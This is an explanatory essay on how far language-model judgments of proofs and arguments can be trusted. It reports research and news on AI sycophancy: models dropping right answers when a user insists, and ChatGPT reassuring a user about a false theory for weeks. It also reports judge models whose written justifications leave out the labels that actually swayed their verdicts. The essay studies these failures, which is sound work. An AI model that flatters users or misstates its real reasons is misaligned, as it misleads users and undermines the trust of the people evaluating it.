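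GPT-4.1's results suggest that it responded to the assertion, not merely to the user's disagreement. It abandoned 47% of its right answers after "The answer should be C", but only 10% after "Are you sure? I think the answer is C", about as many as with the formal prompt. This is consistent with the results on expert notes, where a claim without a source also changed many verdicts.

### Could giving way be reasonable?

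A model that changes its verdict for a user may have a good reason. Whoever wrote a proof knows what a badly chosen symbol was supposed to mean, and a charitable reader will overlook an easily repaired slip. The user may also have noticed something the model missed. For instance, the user was right about the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about polynomials.

Charitable reading can't explain the BrokenMath results. BrokenMath didn't count a model as sycophantic if it corrected the false theorem without saying so and proved the true one, so its sycophancy rates include only claimed proofs of the false statement.

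New information can't explain the rebuttal results, because the argument was the same in both formats. Kim and Khashabi also subtracted the share of right answers that the models abandoned from the share of wrong answers that they corrected. The difference was 24.6 points when the models compared the answers side by side, 21.1 after a full rebuttal and 17.1 after "The answer should be C". The models therefore changed their answers more often when a user objected, but were less selective about which objections they accepted. They should have become more selective if they were treating the user's insistence as evidence, on the grounds that people may object more often when they are right. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* scores this selectivity separately, so that a model can't do well just by refusing to change its answers.

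Swapping the asker's role would rule out both explanations, because the proof and the objection stay the same and which of them the asker wrote is almost no evidence of whether line 3 fails. For someone who only wants a verdict, the lesson from Kim and Khashabi is to present the dispute as a neutral comparison in a new session. A later section examines this remedy.

### Three weeks with ChatGPT

The effect of the user's view can grow over a conversation. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), 13 models talked to users who agreed with a claim, disagreed with it or were neutral. In one set of conversations, the share of cases where the model's position matched the user's rose from 22% to 71% as the conversations went on, and in another from 41% to 78%. If equal numbers of users took each side, a model with fixed opinions would match half of them, so 71%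 should be compared with 50%. To reach 71%, the models would have had to agree with both sides on at least 42% of the claims.

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian corporate recruiter, asked ChatGPT a simple question about mathematics. Over the next three weeks, its replies convinced him that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory and that the future of the world depended on him. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman analysed the transcript for the New York Times, in a report that Longreads recommended in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025). According to Futurism, the exchange took about 300 hours and filled some 3,000 pages. Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time its reply reassured him. By March 2026 he was suing OpenAI (Milton, *Man vs. Machine*, 2026).

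Google's Gemini finally convinced the user that the story was false. Hill and Freedman, whose explanation Longreads quotes, think Gemini recognized this because it got the whole story in the first message, while ChatGPT had helped to build it piece by piece. This is plausible, and it fits the figures on long conversations. But Gemini was also a different model, and one case isn't enough to tell which difference mattered.

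The case also doesn't show how often this happens. It does show that a model can endorse a false theory for weeks, and that asking for a second opinion in the same conversation may not protect the user. The problem doesn't seem to be limited to one company. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* reports that Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet scored even worse than ChatGPT-4o on Spiral-Bench, Sam Paech's test of how readily models feed such delusions. To find out what made the difference for Brooks, one would have to give his finished theory to ChatGPT in a new conversation, and give Gemini the full transcript up to the point where he asked for a reality check.

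## Do a model's stated reasons show what decided its verdict?

A judge model can explain its verdict without mentioning what decided it, though readers naturally take the explanation as an account of how the model reached the verdict. Suppose a judge compares two proofs, A and B, and A carries a professor's name. The judge prefers A and gives as its reason that B skips the case n = 1. Someone then moves the name to B and asks again. If the judge now prefers B on the grounds that A is hard to follow, the name made the difference, and neither explanation mentioned it.

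*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines the faithfulness of a model's explanation as the degree to which its written steps correspond to the computation that produced the answer. Researchers can't observe that computation directly, so in many studies they use a narrower test. They add a cue to the prompt, check whether it changes the answer, and count how often the explanation mentions it.

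### Labels that the justification leaves out

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) ran this test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. The judge had to choose the better text in each pair and briefly explain why. The prompt also labelled each text with an invented date or source, such as a human expert. The researchers then swapped the two labels and asked again.

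The paper describes its measure as the share of verdicts that flip, but calculates it from how often the judge picks the first text. GPT-4o picked the first ELI5 answer in 72 of 100 pairs when that answer was dated 2025 and the other 1950, and in 42 pairs when the dates were swapped. This 30-point shift means that at least 30 verdicts changed when the dates were swapped. More may have changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

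| Favoured label | GPT-4o, ELI5 | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, ELI5 | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 over 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Expert over unknown | 18 | – | – | – |
| Human over unknown | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Human over LLM | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| LLM over unknown | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Justifications that mention the label | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Marioriyad and colleagues derive the order Expert, Human, LLM, Unknown from these figures. Expert's place at the top rests on one model and one dataset, and the researchers never compared Expert with Human directly. Many of the other shifts are small. If only four verdicts changed, they would all go the same way by chance one time in eight. But all 12 comparisons among Human, LLM and Unknown point in the same direction, which makes that part of the order more credible than any single figure.

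The justifications never mentioned a label, but cited strengths such as clarity, fluency or completeness. The prompt may partly explain this, because it required the judge to output its choice before its reason. A language model writes its text in order, so the written reason couldn't have influenced the choice. The judge also had to explain why the chosen text was better, which an author's identity doesn't really do.

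Failing to mention the dates is harder to excuse, because a judge could openly say it preferred the newer answer since an explanation from 1950 may well be out of date. GPT-4o relied on the date most for factual questions, where this reason would make sense, but never gave it.

### Judges that do mention the label

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with six judges and found some exceptions. On ELI5, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the date in 46% of its justifications and Qwen3 235B in 57%, but their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points respectively. On the stories, their verdicts shifted almost as much, but Gemma never mentioned the date and Qwen mentioned it in 5% of cases. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest shift on the stories, 71 points, and never mentioned the date.

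Qwen mentioned the date more often than the date changed the overall result, so a mention doesn't prove that the date decided that particular verdict. Disclosing a reason also doesn't make the verdict right. In the database example from Brown and colleagues, the judge wrote that it was deferring to the expert, and its verdict was wrong, although readers could at least use the admission to see where to look for the mistake.

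These judges are old models that wrote only short justifications. Models trained to reason at length before answering seem to acknowledge planted cues more often. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chua and Evans in which reasoning models acknowledged the influence of such cues in 59% of cases, against 7% for models without that training. The same may not hold for biases that nobody planted. The same paper found that a reasoning model and an ordinary one both favoured minority applicants, and suggests that a model can more easily report the influence of a sentence in its prompt than that of a tendency it picked up in training.

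The exact percentages also depend on the labeler, which is often another language model. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna labeled the same material and produced different absolute rates.

### Changing the labels and comparing the explanations

*Faithful or Fabricated?*, from May 2026, also examines how explanations change with the labels. Let $X$ be the texts, $C$ the labels, $r$ the verdict, $e$ the explanation and $\phi(e)$ some measurable property of the explanation. The judge is cue-invariant if

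$$P(r \mid X, C) = P(r \mid X) \quad \text{and} \quad E[\phi(e) \mid X, C] = E[\phi(e) \mid X]$$

Changing the labels while keeping the texts the same should change neither the verdicts nor the explanations. The paper treats this as necessary for a reliable explanation but not sufficient. A judge could ignore every label and still give a false account of its reasons.

Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters acted as judges and compared pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries, so neither should have won regularly. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties. The judges saw the pairs under five conditions: without labels, with one summary labelled as a language model's and the other as an older program's, with those labels swapped, with meaningless badges, and with swapped labels that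 the researchers later corrected.

The table shows how often each judge preferred summary 1 in 1,000 comparisons when it gave its verdict directly.

| Judge model | No labels | Labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The labels clearly affected the verdicts, but summary 1 kept winning even when the labels were swapped and summary 2 had the "language model" label. Three judges' totals didn't change at all. So the judges weren't simply preferring whichever summary had that label. The presence of labels seems to have mattered more than which summary had which label. When the two summaries were word-for-word identical, the judges called at least 976 of 1,000 pairs a tie despite the labels.

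The evidence about the explanations is weaker. *Faithful or Fabricated?* reports an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, between explanations given with and without labels, even where the verdict stayed the same. By the paper's formula, such explanations would be closer to opposites than to paraphrases, which is hard to believe of two comments on the same summaries. Another measure is how often an explanation resembles a description of the favoured label more than a description of the other one. Mistral scored highest at about 0.43, so even its explanations matched the favoured label less than half the time.

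The researchers also had the judges first quote passages as evidence and make notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The judges then had to score the summaries from those notes alone, without changing the notes. Under this procedure, they called 82% to 94% of the pairs ties, with or without labels. When the researchers corrected the swapped labels, the judges changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts, compared with 76% to 85% when they had given their verdicts directly.

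Notes written before the verdict can influence it, so they are more likely to be the real reasons than a justification added afterwards. Just listing the criteria in the prompt didn't have this effect. With labels, every judge still preferred summary 1 in at least 645 of 1,000 pairs, though the printed version of that prompt again asks for the verdict before the explanation. The summaries in nearly all the pairs were close to equal, so the experiment doesn't show whether a judge that writes notes first still recognises a better summary.

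### What happens inside the judge

In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (July 2026), Xu, Li and colleagues looked for the influence of cues in the model's internal activity. They had seven judges score answers to 4,500 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, with and without cues. Each cue had a favourable and an unfavourable version. For example, a note at the end of the answer said that either 96% or 19% of previous reviewers had rated it high-quality.

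The table shows the average change in Llama 3.1 8B's score compared with the same answer without the cue, which averaged 5.84.

| Cue | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier reviewers' ratings | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Author's social group | −0.19 | −0.94 |
| Citations added, or marked as missing | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Slightly longer or shorter wording | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Claim of careful revision or of no review | +0.77 | −0.57 |
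| GPT-4 or GPT-2 as the source | +0.01 | −0.38 |
| Scholarly or emotional tone | +0.17 | −0.07 |

Unfavourable cues lowered the scores of all seven judges, by an average of 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and up to 0.94 for Qwen3 14B. GPT-4.1's drop was almost the same, 0.35, when it had to explain its reasoning before giving a score. Writing the reasons first therefore does not always remove a cue's influence.

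Oddly, the note claiming 96% approval also lowered Llama's score. The note was part of the text the judge scored, so the judge may have marked the answer down for advertising its own ratings. Xu and colleagues had people compare answers with and without four of the cues, and the participants rated the two versions about equally good. But they saw both versions and could tell that only the cue differed, while the judge scored each version separately.

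To find out how the cues worked, the researchers used much the same method Mammen and colleagues had used for expertise. They selected cases where a cue had moved Llama's score by at least two points, calculated the direction in which the cue had shifted the model's activations (its internal activity), and then added that direction to the activations or subtracted it from them.

Adding the direction for the unfavourable reviewer note shifted the scores of answers without the note by about 3.4 points. A random direction of the same size shifted them by 0.3 points, and directions taken from other cues shifted them by 1.4 on average. Subtracting the reviewer-note direction from answers that did contain the note removed about 61% of the difference in scores.

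This is good evidence that the direction can control the score, though Xu and colleagues don't claim that cues work only through it. They did the steering experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and found related but not identical directions in Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B. Their standard prompt asked only for a number, so they had no justifications to compare with the activations. A useful next experiment would be to have the judge explain its score, subtract the direction, and check whether the score changes while the explanation stays the same.

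### Sound reasons and operative reasons

One could reply that it doesn't matter where a reason came from. A reason is sound if it is true and supports the verdict, and operative if it led the judge to that verdict. Suppose a judge rejects a proof because a label attributes it to a student, and then writes that line 5 divides by zero when a = b. If line 5 does divide by zero in a case the theorem covers, that step fails, so the stated reason is sound even though it wasn't operative.

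A sound reason is enough for a reader who can check line 5, because they can confirm the error themselves instead of relying on the judge's verdict. This works if the objection is specific enough to check and serious enough to settle the dispute. Most of the justifications in *The Silent Judge* were neither, with objections such as "less clear and less complete".

Favourable verdicts rarely come with a reason that is easy to check. If a model's stated reason is that every step follows, the reader can confirm this only by going through the whole proof. A reader who doesn't is trusting a verdict that the author's name may have influenced.

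When a judge compares two critiques, its reasons can be true and still not show what decided its verdict. Suppose one critique is clear but incomplete and the other is complete but hard to read. A judge that favours the first because of its label can praise its clarity. If the labels are swapped, it can praise the other's completeness. Both statements are true, but the label decided which quality counted for more. The same can happen when a judge decides how serious a flaw is. In the erhu example from Brown and colleagues, checking the fact the judge cited would not have shown that the expert's note influenced the verdict.

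A reader who has only a score has no stated reasons to check. If Llama 3.1 8B gives an answer 4 out of 10 after seeing a note about earlier reviewers, the reader can't tell whether it would have given a 6 without the note. Asking for an explanation afterwards doesn't solve this, because the model would be justifying a score it had already given.

A reader can change one thing and ask again in a new conversation. Swapping the labels shows whether they affect the verdict, and a later section discusses removing them. A reader can also repair the flaw that the judge cited. If the judge then accepts the proof, the flaw probably contributed to the rejection. If it still rejects the proof, either there is another flaw or the cited one didn't decide the verdict. Both tests need several runs.

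## Can models judge an argument apart from whether its conclusion is believed?

An evaluator can test whether a professor's name swayed a model's judgment by deleting the name and asking again. The same test doesn't work for the argument's conclusion, which can't be removed and which the model usually already leans toward accepting or rejecting.

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever its premises are. They call it sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. Here are two short arguments:

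- All birds can fly. Penguins are birds. So penguins can fly.
- All penguins are birds. Some birds can't fly. So penguins can't fly.

The first argument is valid despite its absurd conclusion, but it isn't sound because its first premise is false. Every statement in the second argument is true, but it is invalid. Replacing penguins with robins shows why, since all robins are birds and some birds can't fly, but robins can.

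Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument's validity by whether its conclusion is believable. In 1983 the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard published three experiments in which people judged whether conclusions followed from premises. The table shows the percentage of arguments they accepted.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 89 | 56 |
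| Invalid | 71 | 10 |

People accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones. On average, validity raised acceptance by 32 points and believability raised it by 47.

Language models make similar mistakes. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) cites two papers on this. Lampinen and colleagues (2024) reported that models, like people, show content effects, reasoning better or worse about the same logical form depending on the subject matter. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2026) examined models' internal representations and concluded that models conflate validity with plausibility.

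Replacing the words of a syllogism with letters is an easy way to remove the influence of belief. A judge has no reason to disbelieve the conclusion of "All B are F, all P are B, so all P are F". But this doesn't work for informal fallacies, where the mistake is in the content. For example, "Feathers are light, nothing light is dark, so feathers are never dark" becomes "All F are L, no L is D, so no F is D", which is valid. The original fails because "light" means "not heavy" in the first premise and "pale" in the second, and using L for both hides the change of meaning.

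So a judge of ordinary arguments has to consider their content without letting its opinion of the conclusion decide the verdict. Naming a fallacy doesn't show that the judge has done this. For example, Claude Opus 4 attributed a well-known fallacy to the Aunt Dahlia argument, but the premise it cited doesn't commit that fallacy.

### When the evidence supports a surprising answer

Zeevi and colleagues tested newer models on a problem closer to scientific review. Suppose laboratories A, B and C repeat some of each other's experiments under the same conditions, so the true effect of a shared experiment is the same in each laboratory. A copying accident then reverses the direction of every result in some laboratories' records, so that increases appear as decreases and vice versa. If two laboratories report the same direction for a shared experiment, either both sets of records were reversed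 or neither was, and if they report opposite directions, exactly one was.

Suppose A and B agree, B and C agree, but A and C disagree. No account of the accident fits all three comparisons, because the first two imply that A and C agree. The best account fits two of the three.

The real test had 48 cases, each with 12 laboratories and 22 shared experiments. Zeevi and colleagues also told the model whether the accident had hit each of two laboratories, which brought the total to 24 constraints. They built each case so that exactly one answer satisfied 23 constraints, one other satisfied 22, and the rest satisfied at most 21.

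They then wrote the constraints up as 44 laboratory reports, choosing details so that biological expectations favoured the runner-up. In one case, two laboratories reported that poly(I:C), a molecule that cells treat as a sign of viral infection, lowered the activity of a gene called CXCL10. Biologists would expect the activity to rise, so the reports make more biological sense if the accident reversed both records. For a neutral version, they reversed selected pairs of reports to remove the runner-up's biological advantage. Both laboratories now reported a rise in CXCL10 activity, but they still agreed with each other, so the logical constraint was the same.

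The models received each case in five versions. One stated the constraints directly, and two were the prose versions just described. The last two used the prose that favoured the runner-up but asked the model to look for a formal representation first, and one of them added that two laboratories had independently performed each experiment. The table shows how often, in percent, each model gave the best-supported answer.

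| Model | Stated directly | Prose, biology favours runner-up | Prose, neutral | Request to formalize | Request plus pairing hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90 | 65 | 77 | 88 | 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73 | 27 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73 | 13 | 31 | 31 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96 | 27 | 79 | 44 | 92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 31 | 79 | 56 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 0 | 69 | 8 | 63 |

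Opus 5 could clearly solve the logical problem, but it chose the runner-up in 34 of 48 cases when biology favoured that answer, compared with 1 of 48 in the neutral version. Sonnet 5 never gave the best-supported answer when biology favoured a different one.

GPT-5.6 Sol was less sensitive. Its 12.5-point gain in the neutral version could be due to chance, but the effect could also be fairly large, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −4 to 29 points. The lower sensitivity is a little surprising because Zeevi and colleagues had used the same model to help write the experiments and their expected results.

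The pairing hint raised Opus 5's score from 44% to 92%, although it revealed neither the pairs nor the answer, and the runner-up was still more biologically plausible. This suggests that Opus 5 didn't usually put biological plausibility above constraints it had recognised. It may have relied on plausibility when it hadn't worked out which reports to compare. Zeevi and colleagues saw only final answers, so they can't confirm this.

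Preferring the runner-up also isn't obviously bad science, and the paper doesn't claim that it is. The runner-up matched expected biology in 15 to 21 more reports than the best-supported answer did. If biologists' expectations are right 70% of the time and the experiments are independent, a gap of 16 reports, or about eight experiments, favours the runner-up by $(0.7/0.3)^8$, or almost 900 to 1. The runner-up's only disadvantage is that it requires one more error in the records, and such errors are probably more common than 1 in 900.

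Within this task, however, the runner-up was wrong, because it breaks two constraints and the prompt allowed for only one inconsistent relation. A model suggested the expected results, and nobody had independently validated them. A user who asks which conclusion a set of reports supports may or may not want the judge to use its background knowledge, and the answer can depend on which the user wants.

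### The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

A clearer case came from mathematics in July 2026, when a short calculation showed that a widely held belief was false.

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that take $n$ complex numbers to $n$ complex numbers by polynomial formulas. A map's Jacobian determinant, computed from its derivatives, measures how the map stretches space near each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map doesn't merge points that are very close together. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first one. In that case the map can't merge any two points, however far apart.

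Ott-Heinrich Keller stated the conjecture for any number of dimensions in 1939. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* reports that well-known mathematicians, including Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, published proofs that turned out to contain subtle errors. Others had proved restricted versions, computations had confirmed the two-dimensional case for polynomials up to degree 100, and nobody had found a counterexample.

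On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced one that he had found with Claude Fable 5. It takes $(x, y, z)$ to $(P, Q, R)$, where

$$P = (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)$$

$$Q = y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy)$$

$$R = 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z$$

The claim is that the determinant is −2 everywhere and that three different points all map to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. Anyone can check the second part by hand.

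The first point is $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$. Every term except the $z$ in $P$ contains $x$ or $y$, so the result is $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$.

The second point is $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$. Here $xy = -\tfrac32$, so $1+xy = -\tfrac12$ and $4+3xy = -\tfrac12$, while $y^2 = \tfrac94$. This gives

$$P = -\tfrac18 \cdot \tfrac{13}{2} + \tfrac94 \cdot \tfrac14 = -\tfrac{13}{16} + \tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac14$$

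$$Q = -\tfrac32 + 3 \cdot \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac{13}{2} - 3 \cdot \tfrac94 \cdot \tfrac12 = -\tfrac{12}{8} + \tfrac{39}{8} - \tfrac{27}{8} = 0$$

$$R = 2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}{2} = 0$$

The third point is $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$, which is the second with the signs of $x$ and $y$ reversed. That leaves $xy$ and $y^2$ unchanged, so $P$ is still $-\tfrac14$. $Q$ and $R$ only change sign, so they are still zero.

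The determinant is harder to check. On the plane $x = 0$, it is easy to compute by hand and equals −2 for every $y$ and $z$. But the conjecture requires it to be constant everywhere, and no finite list of arbitrary points can establish that, because a polynomial can equal −2 at a thousand points and differ elsewhere. Proving it requires expanding the determinant with $x$, $y$ and $z$ left as symbols and checking that every term except −2 cancels. This is tedious by hand, but a computer algebra program can do it almost instantly.

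Testing random points provides strong evidence that the determinant is constant, because its degree is at most 18. If it weren't constant, a point with each coordinate drawn at random from a million whole numbers would have at most an 18 in a million chance of giving −2.

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, remarks in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the cancellation looks like a miracle. A determinant of that degree could have 1,329 non-constant coefficients, all of which must vanish, while a degree-seven polynomial in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao nevertheless confirms the determinant and the three points, and describes the verification as extremely quick. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions but still open in two.

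Other specialists have since built on the result. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, constructed further counterexamples in every dimension above two and checked the identities in exact arithmetic. Van den Essen, who wrote a book on the conjecture in 2000, showed a simpler way to find such a map in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

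### Fourteen models and a cat

Soon after the announcement, a blogger sent the formula to 14 models that had no web search. The prompt presented it as a possible counterexample found by the user, and included the claimed determinant and the three points. The models' training data came from before the discovery, when the problem was still open.

Seven models confirmed the counterexample, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Five rejected it on the grounds that the determinant isn't constant: GLM 5.2, Nemotron 3 Ultra, Mercury 2, North Mini Code and Laguna XS 2.1. MiniMax M3 ran out of space before it answered. Claude Opus 4.8 gave no verdict, on the grounds that the counterexample was already known and that more information was needed.

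The five rejections were wrong, and a user could have exposed the mistake without knowing any algebraic geometry. If the determinant isn't constant, it differs from −2 at some point. The user could have asked for such a point and had a program calculate the determinant there.

The blogger then tried a less credible story, that a cat had produced the formula by jumping on the keyboard. The models reached broadly similar conclusions, though their answers contained more jokes. GLM 5.2, which had rejected the formula before, seems to have accepted the determinant.

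This was an informal test, with one answer per model and prompt, and it doesn't show that disbelief caused the rejections. Some of these models are small, and long algebra is difficult without a calculator, so they may have made errors. A better experiment would give each model the same formulas without mentioning the conjecture and ask for the determinant. If a model found −2 this way but rejected that value when the prompt named the conjecture, its belief about the conjecture would be the likely cause.

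The test also included no false counterexamples, so a model that accepts any formula a user presents would have been among the seven successes. Many models readily accept a false premise from a user, as the results on altered theorems show. Changing one coefficient so that the determinant is no longer constant would show which of the seven had done the algebra.

### How good does the check have to be?

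A model can sensibly assign a low prior probability to a stranger's refutation of a famous conjecture being correct. Suppose 1 in 100,000 such refutations is correct, and a correct one always passes a check. Bayes' rule applies here as it did to a specialist's endorsement.

Suppose a model does the algebra without running code and wrongly finds a constant determinant in 1 of 20 false cases. Finding one then multiplies the odds that the refutation is correct by 20, which still leaves them at about 5,000 to 1 against, so the model should doubt its own algebra. If two independent programs instead do the calculation exactly, and both wrongly find a constant determinant in only one of ten million false cases, then their finding one makes the odds about 100 to 1 in favour.

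Whether a check should override a strong belief depends on how often the check passes false claims, compared with how rare true claims are. The length of a check matters only because short checks tend to be reliable and easy to repeat. Who proposed the counterexample and how they found it don't matter, as long as the calculation covers everything the claim needs. Checking the three points alone would not have been enough, because many polynomial maps send different points to the same point.

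The formula also supports scepticism about long proofs in prose. If a careful reader would approve one in ten false proofs of a famous conjecture, one reader's approval does little to show that a proof is correct, and a language model's approval should usually count for even less.

A long proof can still overcome a strong prior if it is checked well enough. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 problem about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Nobody could have read that much in a day, but a day later the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it after running several independent checkers on it.

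### The abc conjecture

No short calculation or finished formal proof is available to settle the dispute over the abc conjecture. The conjecture is about whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ that have no common factor and satisfy $a + b = c$. It compares $c$ with the product of the different primes that divide any of the three. For $5 + 27 = 32$, those primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30. The conjecture says that $c$ is rarely much larger than this product. More precisely, for any exponent above 1, $c$ exceeds the product raised to that exponent in only finitely many cases.

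In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University announced a proof based on his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). A journal of his own institute published the four papers in 2021, and they run to about 720 pages. The argument is about the height of an elliptic curve, a number $h$ that measures the curve's arithmetic complexity. In rough outline, Mochizuki claims that multiplying the height by a large number $N$ changes it by no more than a small error $C$. If so, the height can't be large:

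$$Nh \le h + C \quad \Rightarrow \quad h \le \frac{C}{N-1}$$

To get the left-hand inequality, he compares two copies of ordinary arithmetic that share multiplication but not addition. The dispute is mainly about whether this comparison is legitimate, and centres on the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 in the third paper.

Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, and Jakob Stix discussed the proof with Mochizuki in Kyoto in 2018 and concluded that this step fails. In their view, the copies aren't distinct in any way that helps. Once they are identified consistently, the factor $N$ drops out and the inequality reduces to $h \le h + C$, which is true of any height.

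*Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (Joshi, 2025) rejects both accounts. Kirti Joshi, of the University of Arizona, agrees with Mochizuki that many distinct versions of arithmetic exist, but says Mochizuki never proved it. Joshi says his own papers supply the missing construction, using objects that he says Mochizuki has twice dismissed as irrelevant. He repeated his claim to a proof in November 2025, in *FAQ about the proof of the abc-conjecture*.

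| | Do the distinct versions exist? | Does Mochizuki's published proof work? | Is abc proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mochizuki | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scholze and Stix | Not in the way the proof needs | No | No |
| Joshi | Yes, but Mochizuki didn't show it | No, it is incomplete | Yes, by combining his work with Mochizuki's |

According to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*, most specialists agree with Scholze and Stix that the abc conjecture is open and IUT is flawed, though hardly any of them still want to comment. Many number theorists think the conjecture is true but don't accept the IUT proof of it, and belief bias makes it hard to keep those two judgments separate.

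The LANA project, which aims to translate IUT into Lean, has been working in earnest since September 2024. Its members include Yuichiro Hoshi, a colleague of Mochizuki's who works on IUT, and two mathematicians who led an earlier formalization of a theorem by Scholze. ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026) gives their statements from 31 March. The team had repeatedly got stuck at one point. Adam Topaz, a member, said they could now state this point precisely enough to formalize it, but couldn't say whether it reflects a gap in the proof or the limits of their understanding. Hoshi said that many members still see an insurmountable wall between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12. The team planned to present an interim report on 17 July.

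Kiran Kedlaya, another member, considers the status of IUT unresolved. He attributes the apparent inconsistency that Scholze and Stix found to a miscommunication.

The second development is Mochizuki's own attempt to formalize the theory. In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) maintains that the disputed logic is quite simple and that his critics have misinterpreted it. He has no doubt that the argument is correct, so he sees Lean mainly as a way to communicate it. His group has written skeletal code for the last part of the disputed step, but he says it isn't ready for release. The code starts from an intermediate result he calls "3.11.5", so even if the code checks successfully, the derivation of that result would still need to be formalized.

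### Asking models about abc

Opper's *Is the abc conjecture solved?* records that six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all voted no. GPT-5.4 explained that specialists hadn't broadly accepted the proof, and the others gave much the same reason. Several mentioned the objection to Corollary 3.12, but none tried to work out whether the corollary follows.

This was reasonable for the question the models were asked, because whether a problem counts as solved depends largely on whether specialists have accepted a solution. A model can therefore answer by reporting what specialists think. Six matching answers are only slightly stronger evidence than one, because the models were presumably trained on many of the same articles about the dispute. Some models also claimed more than the evidence supports. Gemini called the flaw "unresolvable", which Scholze and Stix may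 believe but Kedlaya doesn't.

The same models would have given a similar and equally reasonable answer about the Jacobian conjecture on 18 July 2026. A day later, a user with the formula could have shown them in a few minutes that their answer was out of date, but nobody has anything comparable for the abc conjecture.

Asking whether Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11 tests a model's judgment, because the question is about the argument itself and reporting the majority view isn't enough to answer it. If the model answers no, the user should ask which inference fails and why Mochizuki's reply doesn't repair it. If it answers yes, the user should ask for the steps that the LANA team couldn't reconstruct. A model that can't answer the follow-up question should say that it is relying on what mathematicians think.

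## How closely do models agree with mathematicians when they grade proofs?

Few people can follow the abc dispute, but mathematicians can grade most ordinary proofs without much trouble. Researchers have therefore been able to compare models' grades with experts' grades on thousands of proofs.

### One bad step

Consider the problem of finding the largest number that divides $n^2(n^2-1)$ for every whole number $n$. Someone submits this solution:

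> For $n = 2$ the expression equals 12, so the answer can't be larger than 12. To see that 12 always works, write the expression as $n \cdot (n-1)n(n+1)$. Of three consecutive numbers, one is divisible by 3 and at least one is even, so their product is divisible by 6. The whole expression is also even. Since it is divisible by 2 and by 6, it is divisible by $2 \cdot 6 = 12$.

The answer is correct, and everything before the last sentence is true. But a number such as 18 can be divisible by both 2 and 6 without being divisible by 12. The same reasoning would show that $(n-1)n(n+1)$ is always divisible by 12, which is false, because it equals 6 when $n = 2$. Without the last step, the solution only shows that 6 divides the expression.

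The repair is short. If $n$ is even, 4 divides $n^2$. If $n$ is odd, $n-1$ and $n+1$ are both even, so 4 divides their product. Since 3 and 4 have no common factor and both divide the expression, 12 does too.

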